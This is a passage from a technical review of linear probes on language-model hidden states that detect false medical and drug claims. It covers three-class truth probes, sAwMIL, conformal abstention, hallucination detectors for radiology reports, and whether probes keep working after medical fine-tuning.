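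Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including two Llama models adapted for medicine. They let the two-class probes abstain when a hidden state looked unlike the true and false examples, but the probes still often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false. Probes trained with all three labels did substantially better. As they acknowledge, though, invented names are only a stand-in for things a model doesn't know. Real new drugs often have informative names. The ending "-tinib", for example, marks a type of drug used mostly against cancer. A probe trained on invented names may therefore not recognise when a real drug is missing from the language model's training data.

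### What happens when neither statements count as true

A developer who wants a simple warning could reasonably group the "neither" statements with the false ones, since a clinician should be warned about both. The probe then separates "true" from "not true". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) started from this grouping in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and tested how much it matters. They applied their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), to 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters.

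They first trained a probe to separate true claims from everything else. Then, leaving the language model unchanged, they relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many held-out true claims it classified differently. For medicine, they used the 1,000 "neither" statements from Medical Indications and another 1,000 whose names followed the letter patterns of fictional names. They also collected 804 statements about drugs and diseases from fiction, which were probably in the models' training data. As a control, they used random vectors with the same statistics as real hidden states.

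The main probe was sAwMIL, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed to use all the tokens in a statement. It originally accepted 89% of the true medical claims. Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-averages probe. These are the pooled results for medicine.

| Group relabelled as true | Accepted claims lost, sAwMIL | Rejected claims gained, sAwMIL | Accepted claims lost, difference of averages |
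|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of real names | 3.0% | 52% | 5.7% |
| Invented, letter patterns of fictional names | 3.1% | 23% | 8.2% |
| Fictional | 1.9% | 37% | 4.7% |
| Random vectors | 3.1% | 14% | 54% |

Both probes lost more true claims with invented entities than with fictional ones. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, but the medical results only weakly support this explanation. sAwMIL lost just as many claims with random vectors as with invented drugs, and the fictional group was smaller, so fewer labels changed. The fictional drugs were also not very familiar. In Med42, one of the medical Llama models, the key terms had an average probability of 0.397 in true claims, 0.065 in fictional ones and 0.039 in invented ones.

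The gains are larger than the losses and matter more in practice. When invented drugs counted as true, sAwMIL accepted about half of the true claims it had previously rejected. This may not be an improvement, because Dies and colleagues tested only true claims. The probe could also have started accepting more false claims, which would make it a worse monitor. The difference-of-averages probe was far more fragile. It stopped accepting over half of the claims it had previously accepted when random vectors were added to the true examples, because they shifted the average that defines its direction. A developer who uses this probe should check the true claims for odd entries before training it.

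Dies and colleagues also ran a version with prompts, in which they put 100 statements from one of the groups before a true claim and asked the model whether the claim was true, false or neither. Across claims about cities, medicine and word definitions, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true claims they had accepted without the added text. An earlier version of the paper reports results for medicine from 16 models. Invented statements made the models drop 66% of the true claims they had accepted, and fictional statements made them drop 60%. The models had accepted only 41% of the true claims before the statements were added.

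Prompting was thus much less stable than probing, but the two experiments changed different things. Relabelling moves the classifier's boundary and leaves the hidden states unchanged. The prompting experiment added 100 strange sentences to the model's input, which changes all the hidden states that follow. The comparison doesn't show whether a probe would stay stable if the same sentences came before the claim it reads. That test would be more relevant to a monitor because a monitor has to work on long conversations.

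The claims that changed sides can also help find bad labels. Dies and colleagues grouped them by their hidden states and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest what each group had in common. Near-correct treatments, such as morphine for colic, came up in 12 models. Pairs of a specific term and a broad one, such as doxycycline and "bacterial infections", came up in nine, and experimental drugs in seven. Confusion between treatment and side effect came up in four, as with coronary artery disease and ponatinib, a leukaemia drug that can block arteries. Pharmacists might well disagree about many of these claims, so some of the instability may come from the labels. Rechecking the claims that changed sides would be an easy first step in cleaning a dataset.

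### Labelling claims from a model's own answers

A team can test a monitor on realistic errors by labelling claims from answers the model has already written. Suppose an answer contains this advice: "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily for his atrial fibrillation. It needs no routine clotting tests, and he can stay on ketoconazole." Apixaban is a blood thinner, and ketoconazole is an antifungal drug that raises the level of apixaban in the blood.

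1. **Split the answer into atomic claims.** This one contains at least four: apixaban is indicated to prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation, the usual dose is 5 mg twice daily, it needs no routine clotting tests, and patients can take the full dose with ketoconazole. Each claim should keep its conditions, such as the type of atrial fibrillation, and a link to the original words, because rewording a claim changes its hidden states.

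2. **Check each claim against a drug reference.** The current product label for the relevant country is a good start. Here it supports the first three claims, with exceptions for some patients, but not the fourth. Absence from the reference doesn't make a claim false, so off-label uses need a check against guidelines. If no such drug exists, the label is "neither". The strength of the evidence belongs in a separate field, since a true claim can rest on weak studies.

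3. **Have clinicians adjudicate.** Two pharmacists or physicians label the claims independently, without seeing the probe's scores, and a third settles disagreements. They need a "disputed" option, or they will have to force contested claims into true or false.

4. **Measure agreement before settling the disagreements.** Raw agreement is misleading when most claims are true, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two pharmacists label 200 claims. They agree that 170 are true and 14 are false, and they split on the other 16, with each calling eight of them false. They agree on 92% of the claims, but chance alone would give 80%, so κ is only 0.59. There are also more disputed claims than agreed false ones, so the team should report the probe's results both with and without the disputed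 claims.

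## Training a probe and reading a claim with it

Fitting a probe to labelled claims is quick because the language model needs no further training. It is harder to decide which hidden states to collect and how to test the probe on facts that weren't in its training data.

### Collecting the hidden states

A developer runs each labelled claim through the language model and saves the hidden state of a chosen token at a chosen layer. For a short claim such as "Amoxicillin treats influenza", this is usually the last token. The probe gets only these hidden-state vectors and the labels. The format should stay the same throughout, because even an added instruction or full stop changes the hidden states.

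In longer text, the last token may have little to do with the claim. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes two other rules for choosing tokens, both used with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers saved the hidden state of the answer letter. For longer cybersecurity answers, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the standard codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, skipping codes that the model had copied from the prompt. A drug monitor could do the same with the drug names and doses that a model introduces, but this rule doesn't cover every answer. The study excluded answers without any such codes because they gave no vector.

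A probe can also run on the prompt before the model has written anything. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averages it over four versions of the same physics question, and predicts whether the model's answers are sensitive to a shortcut. This leaves time to intervene, but the probe can only indicate that an error is likely, since there is no claim to judge yet.

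Some researchers fix the layer in advance. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses the layer 70% of the way through the model, which is block 19 of 28, counting from zero. The same output is number 20 in the software's list of hidden states, so a developer who mixes up the two numbers gets the wrong layer without an error message.

The alternative is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this for the drug claims in Medical Indications. Depending on the model, the best layer was between 26% and 63% of the way through with sAwMIL, and between 39% and 89% with a simpler probe. A layer that works for one model and probe is thus only a starting point for a different model or probe.

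### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Logistic regression turns a hidden state h into a probability p that the claim is true:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds the probe's weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

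as small as possible, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Confident mistakes cost the most. A true claim adds 0.11 to the total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1.

A probe with this many weights can easily overfit its training data. Medical Indications has 3,849 training statements, and a hidden state often has 4,096 numbers, each with its own weight. With more weights than statements, a linear probe can almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training statements therefore doesn't show that the probe will work on new ones. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the data.

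Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe needs no gradual adjustment. It uses the average hidden state of the true claims, μ₁, and of the false claims, μ₀:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, score = w · (h − m).

The probe labels a claim "true" if its score is positive and "false" if it is negative. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the true claims average (3, 1) and the false claims (1, 2). The direction w is then (2, −1) and the midpoint m is (2, 1.5). If a new claim has the hidden state (2.5, 1), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.5, −0.5). Its score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = +1.5, so the probe labels it true.

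Applying σ to this score gives 0.82, but that doesn't mean the claim has an 82% chance of being true. If every hidden state were twice as large, the score would be 6 and σ would give 0.998, although nothing about the claim had changed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise point out that, for probes that measure distance from a boundary, squeezing the distance into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

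The simple version also doesn't account for how widely the claims spread in each dimension. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad correct for this by multiplying the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes that spread. If the variance in the example is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation, the corrected direction is (0.5, −1). A claim's first coordinate now counts for less because it varies more among claims with the same label. The claim at (2.5, 1) still scores as true, at +0.75, but a claim at (2.5, 2) changes from true to false, with its score falling from +0.5 to −0.25.

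### Choosing the layer and testing on unseen facts

A developer needs at least three sets of claims: one to fit the probes, one to choose among layers and settings, and one to test the final choice. Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the result, because one of about 30 layers is likely to do well partly by luck. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report each probe's score at its best-performing layer. The 95% confidence intervals for most of their results on drug claims extend 0.02 to 0.04 either way, so luck could explain only a small lead.

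Their split keeps each drug-disease pair together, but the same drug can appear in training with one disease and in testing with another. A probe might then do better on the test by learning something about the drug, such as that claims about it are usually true. A stricter test would hold out every claim about a drug or class of drugs. *Confidence Without Cause* uses this kind of test, leaving out one family of related questions at a time.

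That study also compares its probe with eight predictors that use no hidden states. One combines nine simple measurements, including the prompt's length and the model's uncertainty about the next token. A drug probe needs a similar comparison. If the length of the claim and the rarity of the drug's name predict errors as well as the probe does, there is no reason to read the hidden states.

### How sAwMIL reads every token

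Last-token probes rely on the model carrying information about truth to the end of a claim. sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning) instead treats every token as a possible source of this information. This is difficult because the labels apply to whole statements, such as "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina", and not to their individual tokens.

The method therefore treats each statement as a bag of tokens. To train a classifier that detects truth, it assumes that a true statement contains at least one token with a truth signal, while false statements and statements that are neither true nor false contain none. Training has three stages.

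1. **Fit a first classifier to the bags.** This is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Every token from a false or neither statement should score −1 or lower. For a true statement, only the average over its tokens matters. If one of eight tokens carries the signal and scores +1 while the other seven score −1, the average is −0.75, so the classifier requires at least that. In both cases it allows some violations at a cost.
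2. **Relabel the tokens.** The first classifier scores all tokens from the true statements. A token gets a positive label only if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part of the statement that settles whether it is true. In a drug claim, that part is the disease. All other tokens become negative examples, including "is indicated for".
3. **Fit the final classifier to the relabelled tokens.** This is an ordinary SVM, which no longer needs to know which token came from which statement.

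Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeated this to get three classifiers, one each for separating true, false and neither from the rest. They then rescaled the three scores and converted them into probabilities that add up to one. The second stage is easy with templates because the disease always comes last. For ordinary medical prose, someone would have to mark the decisive words in the training data.

### Conformal prediction

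The last part of sAwMIL, conformal prediction, lets the probe abstain. Instead of always returning one label, it returns the set of labels that are plausible for a claim. For each label y, it computes a misfit score,

(1 − (p_y − p_other))/2,

where p_y is the label's probability and p_other is the highest probability among the other labels. If a claim gets 0.45 for true, 0.40 for neither and 0.15 for false, the misfit scores are 0.475, 0.525 and 0.65. The method has already computed the misfit of the correct label for each claim in a separate calibration set. It keeps a label unless that label fits worse than about 90% of the correct labels did. If this cut-off were 0.6, the claim's set would be "true or neither", and the probe would abstain. It commits to an answer only if exactly one label remains.

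The sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average if the new claims come from the same distribution as the calibration claims. Claims from a chatbot's answer would not meet this condition if the calibration claims all followed a template. Even when the condition is met, the error rate can exceed 10% among claims that get a single label. For example, if 20 of 100 claims get two labels, always including the correct one, all ten errors that the guarantee allows could fall among the other 80, for an error rate of 12.5%.

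Adding conformal prediction to a true-or-false probe doesn't make up for its lack of a "neither" class. To compare such probes with sAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a conformal step too, and counted a statement as neither when that step didn't leave exactly one label. But the misfit score for these probes depends only on how far a hidden state lies to one side of the boundary, so the further it is on the true side, the better "true" appears to fit, however unusual the state is. These probes can therefore abstain only near the boundary. On Medical Indications, the difference-of-means probe recognised only about a tenth to a third of the statements about invented drugs as neither, depending on the model.

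### Results on drug claims

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with four other probes on 16 open models. The first was the difference-of-means probe. The second, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), finds one direction for truth and another for whether a statement contains "not", then classifies claims by their positions along both. The third, supervised PCA, uses the labels to compress the hidden state into a few numbers, then applies logistic regression. The fourth was an SVM trained on last tokens with all three labels.

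They scored each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing or giving every statement the same label. The table shows the average MCC on Medical Indications over the 16 models. The probes in the second column received every token as input, with no information about the decisive token's position.

| Probe | Last token | Every token |
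|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| TTPD | about 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Supervised PCA | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Three-class SVM | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL | 0.87 | 0.87 |

sAwMIL scored between 0.83 and 0.88 on every model. However, these figures apparently leave out the statements on which it abstained. When it had to answer every time, its average was 0.79, slightly below the 0.82 of the three-class SVM, which always answers. For short claims with a known ending, most of the gain over the older probes therefore seems to come from training on neither statements, not from reading every token.

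Training on all tokens matters when we don't know which token is decisive. The last-token probes were not trained on the hidden states of words like "treatment", so a stray high score on one of those words could determine the label. With Gemma-7B, the difference-of-means probe labeled every drug statement true, including the false and invented ones. A monitor that scans a long answer would have the same problem.

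Prompting did worse than any probe that read the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave each model a numbered list of verdicts and used the probabilities it assigned to the numbers. The average MCC on drug claims was 0.29, and the best, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was 0.52. Some of the low scores came from models without instruction training, but the instruction-tuned ones also favoured one answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected 46% of the true drug claims and labelled 86% of the invented ones false. MCC penalises this bias, whereas AUROC ignores it as long as true claims still rank above false ones. This may partly explain why Mishra and colleagues found that asking the model worked as well as their probe.

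A probe trained on general facts worked on drug claims, but less well than one trained on drug claims. Without abstention, sAwMIL averaged 0.62 on drug claims after training on city locations and 0.72 after training on word definitions, compared with 0.79 after training on drug claims. All three datasets consist of short template sentences, so this comparison tests a change of subject more than a change of style.

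Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the models write. They cut a statement off just before the decisive part, pushed the last hidden state along the direction or against it, and measured how the log-probabilities of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length changed. The effect specific to the correct ending is

(Δ⁺correct − Δ⁻correct) − (Δ⁺random − Δ⁻random),

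where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes after a push in each direction. If the two pushes change the correct disease by +0.6 and −0.5 and a random one by +0.2 and −0.1, the specific effect is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. A direction that made all endings more likely by the same amount would get zero.

With the stronger of two pushes, sAwMIL's truth direction had a statistically significant specific effect in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 40 for TTPD's, 34 for the three-class SVM's and 24 for the difference-of-means probe's. The test counts effects of either sign, so it shows that the direction affects the choice of ending, but not that a push towards "true" always favours the correct ending.

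### True and false are not opposite ends of one axis

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate classifiers for true and false, so they could check whether the two directions are opposites, as a two-class linear probe assumes. They used cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions were not opposites, and sAwMIL's were less opposed than the three-class SVM's. They also computed the effective rank, which is close to 1 if both directions lie on one axis and can't exceed 2. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the SVM.

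A small example shows why a second dimension helps. Suppose a typical true claim lies at (1, 0), a typical false claim at (−1, 0), and a typical claim about an invented drug at (0, −1). The truth classifier uses the direction (2, 1), and the falsity classifier uses (−2, 1).

| Claim | Truth score | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| True, at (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| False, at (−1, 0) | −2 | 2 |
| Invented drug, at (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

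The invented drug scores low on both scores, which would be impossible if one were always the negative of the other. A monitor could then flag the claim to a clinician as one the model has no basis for, rather than as false.

In the same example, the true and false claims lie at opposite ends of a single line. The two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.6 rather than −1 only because both classifiers must also exclude the invented drugs. The same could happen in a real model if invented names produce unusual hidden states simply because the names are unusual. The results are therefore good evidence that separating the three classes takes more than one axis, but weaker evidence that a model represents truth and falsity separately when it knows the drug.

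### Finding the claims in a long answer

All these experiments used one claim at a time. A clinical answer may contain dozens of claims, mixed with greetings, questions and advice that is neither true nor false, so a monitor has to find each claim before scoring it.

Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024), in *ReXTrust*, did this for chest X-ray reports written by MedVersa, a medical model that processes images and text. They split each report into findings, each with a single claim. For example, they split "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three findings. They then took the hidden states of every token in each finding at layer 16. A small attention module combined these vectors and produced the probability that the finding was a hallucination.

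To get labels, they had GPT-4o compare each finding with the radiologist's report on the same images. A finding counted as a hallucination if that report supported it only partly or not at all. They trained the detector on 1,923 studies from 231 patients and tested it on 424 studies from 58 other patients.

The detector's AUROC was 0.875 over all findings and 0.896 over the clinically significant ones, meaning those that GPT-4o labeled as requiring emergency treatment or other clinical action. The best competing method, RadFlag, scored 0.800. It has the model write the report several times and checks whether the versions support each finding. Using the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions gave an AUROC of 0.736.

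A simpler version of the detector, which scored each token separately and averaged the scores, reached 0.868. Its confidence interval overlaps heavily with the full detector's, so the attention module added little, and most of the benefit came from the hidden states and the training labels.

Accuracy also varied by type of finding. Hardy and colleagues calculated F1 scores, which combine the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, using only findings with very high or very low risk scores. The F1 was 0.91 for findings that mention pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can need emergency treatment) and 0.58 for tubes. A detector can therefore have a good overall AUROC and still perform poorly on a serious type of error.

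These results are closer to clinical use than those from template sentences, because the model produced the errors itself. But the labels measure agreement with one radiologist's report, so a correct finding that the radiologist left out counts as a hallucination. The claims also describe what is visible in an image, so they don't train a detector to judge whether a drug treats a disease.

Probes can also save computing time on long answers. Many detectors make the model answer the same question several times and check the answers for contradictions. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, trained a probe that needs only one answer. On open models with up to 405 billion parameters, it performed about as well as the repeated-answer methods while using up to 100 times less computation.

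Han and colleagues also found that their probes, applied to the hidden states of smaller open models, worked on text from models the probes hadn't been trained on. A hospital could in principle check a closed medical model's answers by running them through an open model and probing its hidden states. Those states would reflect what the open model has learned about the drug, which may be less than the closed model has learned.

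A probe can also score each token as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained token-level probes to detect invented names, dates and citations, with labels based on web searches. They chose such entities because it is clear which tokens belong to them. This suits a fabricated trial well, but a drug interaction is harder to locate. No single word is wrong in "he can stay on ketoconazole", because the error depends on the apixaban prescribed in the previous sentence.

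### Hidden states and adverse drug reactions

In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states that Gemma 2 9B computes for drug names and converted them into more interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large set. They then trained linear classifiers to predict whether a drug causes acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, a heart attack or gastrointestinal bleeding. The classifiers did well on an established set of drugs with known effects.

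This suggests that a general model's hidden states carry useful information about side effects. But the classifiers work from a drug's name rather than a statement about it, so they are not truth probes. Given only the word "ibuprofen", a classifier can't distinguish the claim that ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding from the claim that it doesn't. The study also didn't test whether the hidden states reveal when the model is writing something false about a drug.

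Such a classifier could succeed even if the model hasn't learned the side effect. If the hidden states group similar drugs together, labels for ibuprofen and naproxen may be enough to predict that a related painkiller causes bleeding. Holding out whole drug classes would help distinguish what the model has learned about the side effect from similarity between drugs. To turn the experiment into a test of a claim monitor, researchers could pair each drug with reactions it does and doesn't cause, and write affirmative and negated claims about them. They could then check whether one probe can judge claims about drugs and reactions that were absent from its training data.

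## Testing whether the signal survives medical fine-tuning

Medical fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same drug claim produces different hidden states before and after fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base model may stop working even if the medical model separates true claims from false ones just as well. Researchers have trained new probes on several medical models and found a usable signal, strong for short drug claims and often weak for exam questions. No published study appears to have tested a base model's probe, unchanged, on drug claims in a medical model fine-tuned from that base.

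### Three ways to check a probe after training

After fine-tuning a model for medicine, a developer can test whether a refitted probe still finds the signal. The developer can also test whether the original probe, left unchanged, still ranks true claims above false ones, and whether its old threshold still separates them.

The two-number example from the previous section shows how the answers can differ. True claims had an average hidden state of (3, 1), and false claims had an average of (1, 2). The probe's direction was (2, −1) and its midpoint was (2, 1.5). A new claim at (2.5, 1) scored +1.5, so the probe labelled it true.

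Suppose medical training moves every hidden state by (−1, +0.5). The new claim is now at (1.5, 1.5), and the frozen probe gives it a score of 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0 = −1.0. The label changes to false, although the claim is the same and the model may know the drug as well as before. Every score has dropped by 2.5, so the ranking and the AUROC haven't changed, and only the threshold is wrong. The average true claim now scores exactly 0, so about half of all true claims would trigger a warning.

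This is easy to repair. The developer runs the same claims through both models, averages the difference between the hidden states and moves the midpoint by that amount, to (1, 2). The new claim then scores +1.5 again. The repair needs no labels, because true and false claims have moved equally.

Suppose training leaves the midpoint where it was but moves the class averages around it. True claims now average (2.5, 2.5) and false ones (1.5, 0.5), so the averages differ by (1, 2). The frozen probe scores both averages 0 and does no better than chance at any threshold. A refitted difference-of-means probe uses the direction (1, 2) and scores the averages +2.5 and −2.5, as far apart as before training.

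| Effect of the training | Refitted probe | Frozen probe's ranking | Old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all hidden states equally | works | works | fails |
| Turns the truth direction by 90 degrees | works | chance | fails |
| Makes true and false claims alike | chance | chance | fails |

Real training probably does some of each. A refitted probe's success is also harder to interpret because the probe is trained on fresh labels. It can pick up any cue that separates the classes in the medical model, including one that the base model's probe never used. Its success shows that the medical model contains usable information, but not that the original signal survived.

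### Refitted probes on drug claims

The best evidence on drug claims is in the appendices of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. Two of their 16 models were Llama models adapted for medicine, Llama3-Med42-8B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. The closest models they tested for comparison are Llama-3-8B, which has had no chat training, and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They didn't test Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3-8B, which would be the most direct comparison.

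The table shows Matthews correlation coefficients (1 is perfect, 0 is guessing) on their Medical Indications dataset. They refitted each probe on each model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bio-Medical-Llama | Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Three-class SVM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| TTPD | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Difference of means | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
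| Asking the model | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL trained on city claims | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With sAwMIL, the four models score almost the same, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Medical training evidently didn't destroy the signal, but it didn't strengthen it either, which is more surprising because the medical models were presumably trained on more text about drugs. The dataset's incorrect drug-disease pairs are random matches rather than near-misses, so the test may be too easy to reveal a moderate loss or gain.

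The last row shows a harder test, in which the probe was trained on claims about cities and countries and then tested on drug claims in the same model. It did much better in Med42 (0.78) than in Bio-Medical-Llama (0.62), and the confidence intervals are far apart. Both are medical versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so developers can't assume that all medical fine-tuning affects a probe in the same way.

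Chat training may explain part of this gap. Across all their models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes transferred better between subjects in chat models (average score 0.77) than in models without chat training (0.68). Both medical models are chat models, but only Med42 resembles the chat model in the table, while Bio-Medical-Llama resembles the one without chat training. Perhaps Bio-Medical-Llama's training undid some of the benefit of chat training, but there is no way to tell without results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

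sAwMIL performed best at layer 13 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 11 in Bio-Medical-Llama and layer 8 in Med42. Some of this variation may be chance. But a developer who freezes a probe also fixes its layer, and the best layer for the base model may not be the best one for the medical model fine-tuned from it.

### Refitted probes on exam questions

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested three medical models and one general model on about 21,000 questions each. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The questions came from two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA, and from two versions of PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. Experts labeled one version of PubMedQA, and the other is larger and machine-generated.

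Vankadaru and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression probe for each model. The probe used the activations of a layer's MLP neurons, which process each token separately, whereas most truth probes use the residual stream. Each layer has 11,008 or 14,336 of these neurons, depending on the model. The researchers took the activations from around the point where the model starts its answer, tried every layer and reported the best result.

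| Model | Base model | Wrong answers | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.6% | 0.808 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 55.7% | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 0.863 | 0.785 |

The fourth column suggests that medical models' errors are detectable, though slightly less so than a general model's. But the last column shows that within MedQA, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA did little better than guessing.

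The gap is probably because the four datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron was wrong on 74% of the MedQA questions but on only 5% of the machine-generated PubMedQA questions. A probe can therefore get a good overall score by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Based on the published counts of right and wrong answers, a detector that knew only the name of the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, 0.72 for BioMistral and 0.67 for Llama-3.1. For PMC-LLaMA, that is within 0.01 of the real probe. The probes may not work this way, but the overall scores can't rule it out, and a monitor that could only tell exam questions from research abstracts would be of no use to a hospital.

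The scores within single datasets are a better guide, and they vary widely.

| Dataset | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.722 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.785 |
| PubMedQA, expert labels | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.719 | 0.834 |
| PubMedQA, machine-generated | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.778 | 0.974 |

On the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, BioMistral and Meditron did slightly better than Llama-3.1. On the exams, all three medical models did much worse. The machine-generated set is the least reliable comparison because there were few errors to detect, only 89 for Llama-3.1.

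### Why these scores don't isolate medical training

Vankadaru and colleagues didn't test the base model of any of the three medical models, so we can't conclude that medical training weakened the signal on exam questions. Meditron comes from Llama 2 and PMC-LLaMA from the original LLaMA, both older than Llama-3.1 and trained on less text. Probes on those base models might have done just as badly before the medical training. Llama-3.1 has also had chat training, which Meditron's and PMC-LLaMA's continued pretraining on medical papers doesn't include.

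AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so it doesn't depend directly on how common errors are. But a very high error rate can still lower it, because more of the right answers are lucky guesses. MedMCQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses is wrong 75% of the time. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were wrong on 71%, so most of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Lucky and unlucky guesses both reflect a lack of knowledge, and there may be nothing in the hidden states to distinguish them. Llama-3.1 was wrong on only 22% of these questions, so its right answers mostly reflect knowledge, which gives a probe something to detect.

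A low score on MedMCQA could mean that the model has lost its veracity signal or that it never knew the answers. Short drug claims partly avoid this problem because the test doesn't depend on which option the model picks. But if the model doesn't know the drug, the probe will still have no signal to detect.

The signal also seems narrower in the medical models. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on MedMCQA and tested it on MedQA, it scored 0.762 in Llama-3.1 but 0.614 in BioMistral, 0.511 in Meditron and 0.492 in PMC-LLaMA. Both datasets are multiple-choice medical exams, so switching between them is a fairly small change. The same two explanations apply, since a probe that didn't pick up the signal in training can't detect it in a new dataset.

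These probes may also be measuring how difficult a question is for the model rather than whether a particular statement is true. When Vankadaru and colleagues used activations from the prompt instead of the answer, the overall scores were almost the same, at 0.790 for BioMistral, 0.793 for Meditron, 0.768 for PMC-LLaMA and 0.843 for Llama-3.1. Most of the signal was therefore present before the model answered. If the probes do measure difficulty, they could flag a question about warfarin as hard for the model, but they couldn't identify the false sentence in an answer.

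### The signal is spread over many neurons

How a model stores the signal affects how easily training could damage it. Earlier work on general-purpose models linked hallucinations to fewer than 0.1% of neurons. If medical models relied on such a small group, a little fine-tuning that changed those neurons might remove the signal.

Vankadaru and colleagues tested the probe with different numbers of neurons, chosen in two ways. They either ranked the neurons by how well each one separated right answers from wrong ones and kept the best, or picked neurons at random. The top-ranked neurons did better only in small groups, mainly below about 50. At around 300 neurons, the two methods performed about equally well.

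| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

The probe trained on the whole layer did worse than the one trained on 500 random neurons from that layer. With more than 10,000 inputs and about 17,000 training examples, the whole-layer probe probably fitted chance patterns. Adding more of the model's activations can therefore make a probe worse.

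Much of the signal also lies along a single direction. Vankadaru and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations vary most. Scoring each activation only by its position along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79. In the three medical models, these scores were within 0.04 of the full probe's. This would fit a probe that mainly separates exam questions from research questions, since format is likely one of the largest sources of variation.

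The most important neurons also changed with token position. The lists of the top 50 neurons at the two positions compared overlapped by only 0.4% to 3.2%. The overall pattern of activations was still similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means the same arrangement. Different neurons therefore seem to carry much the same information at different positions.

This redundancy should help the signal survive training, because a refitted probe can use whichever neurons still carry the signal. It protects a frozen probe less, because small shifts in several hundred neurons during training can add up to a large change in the probe's score.

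### Changing the neurons didn't correct the answers

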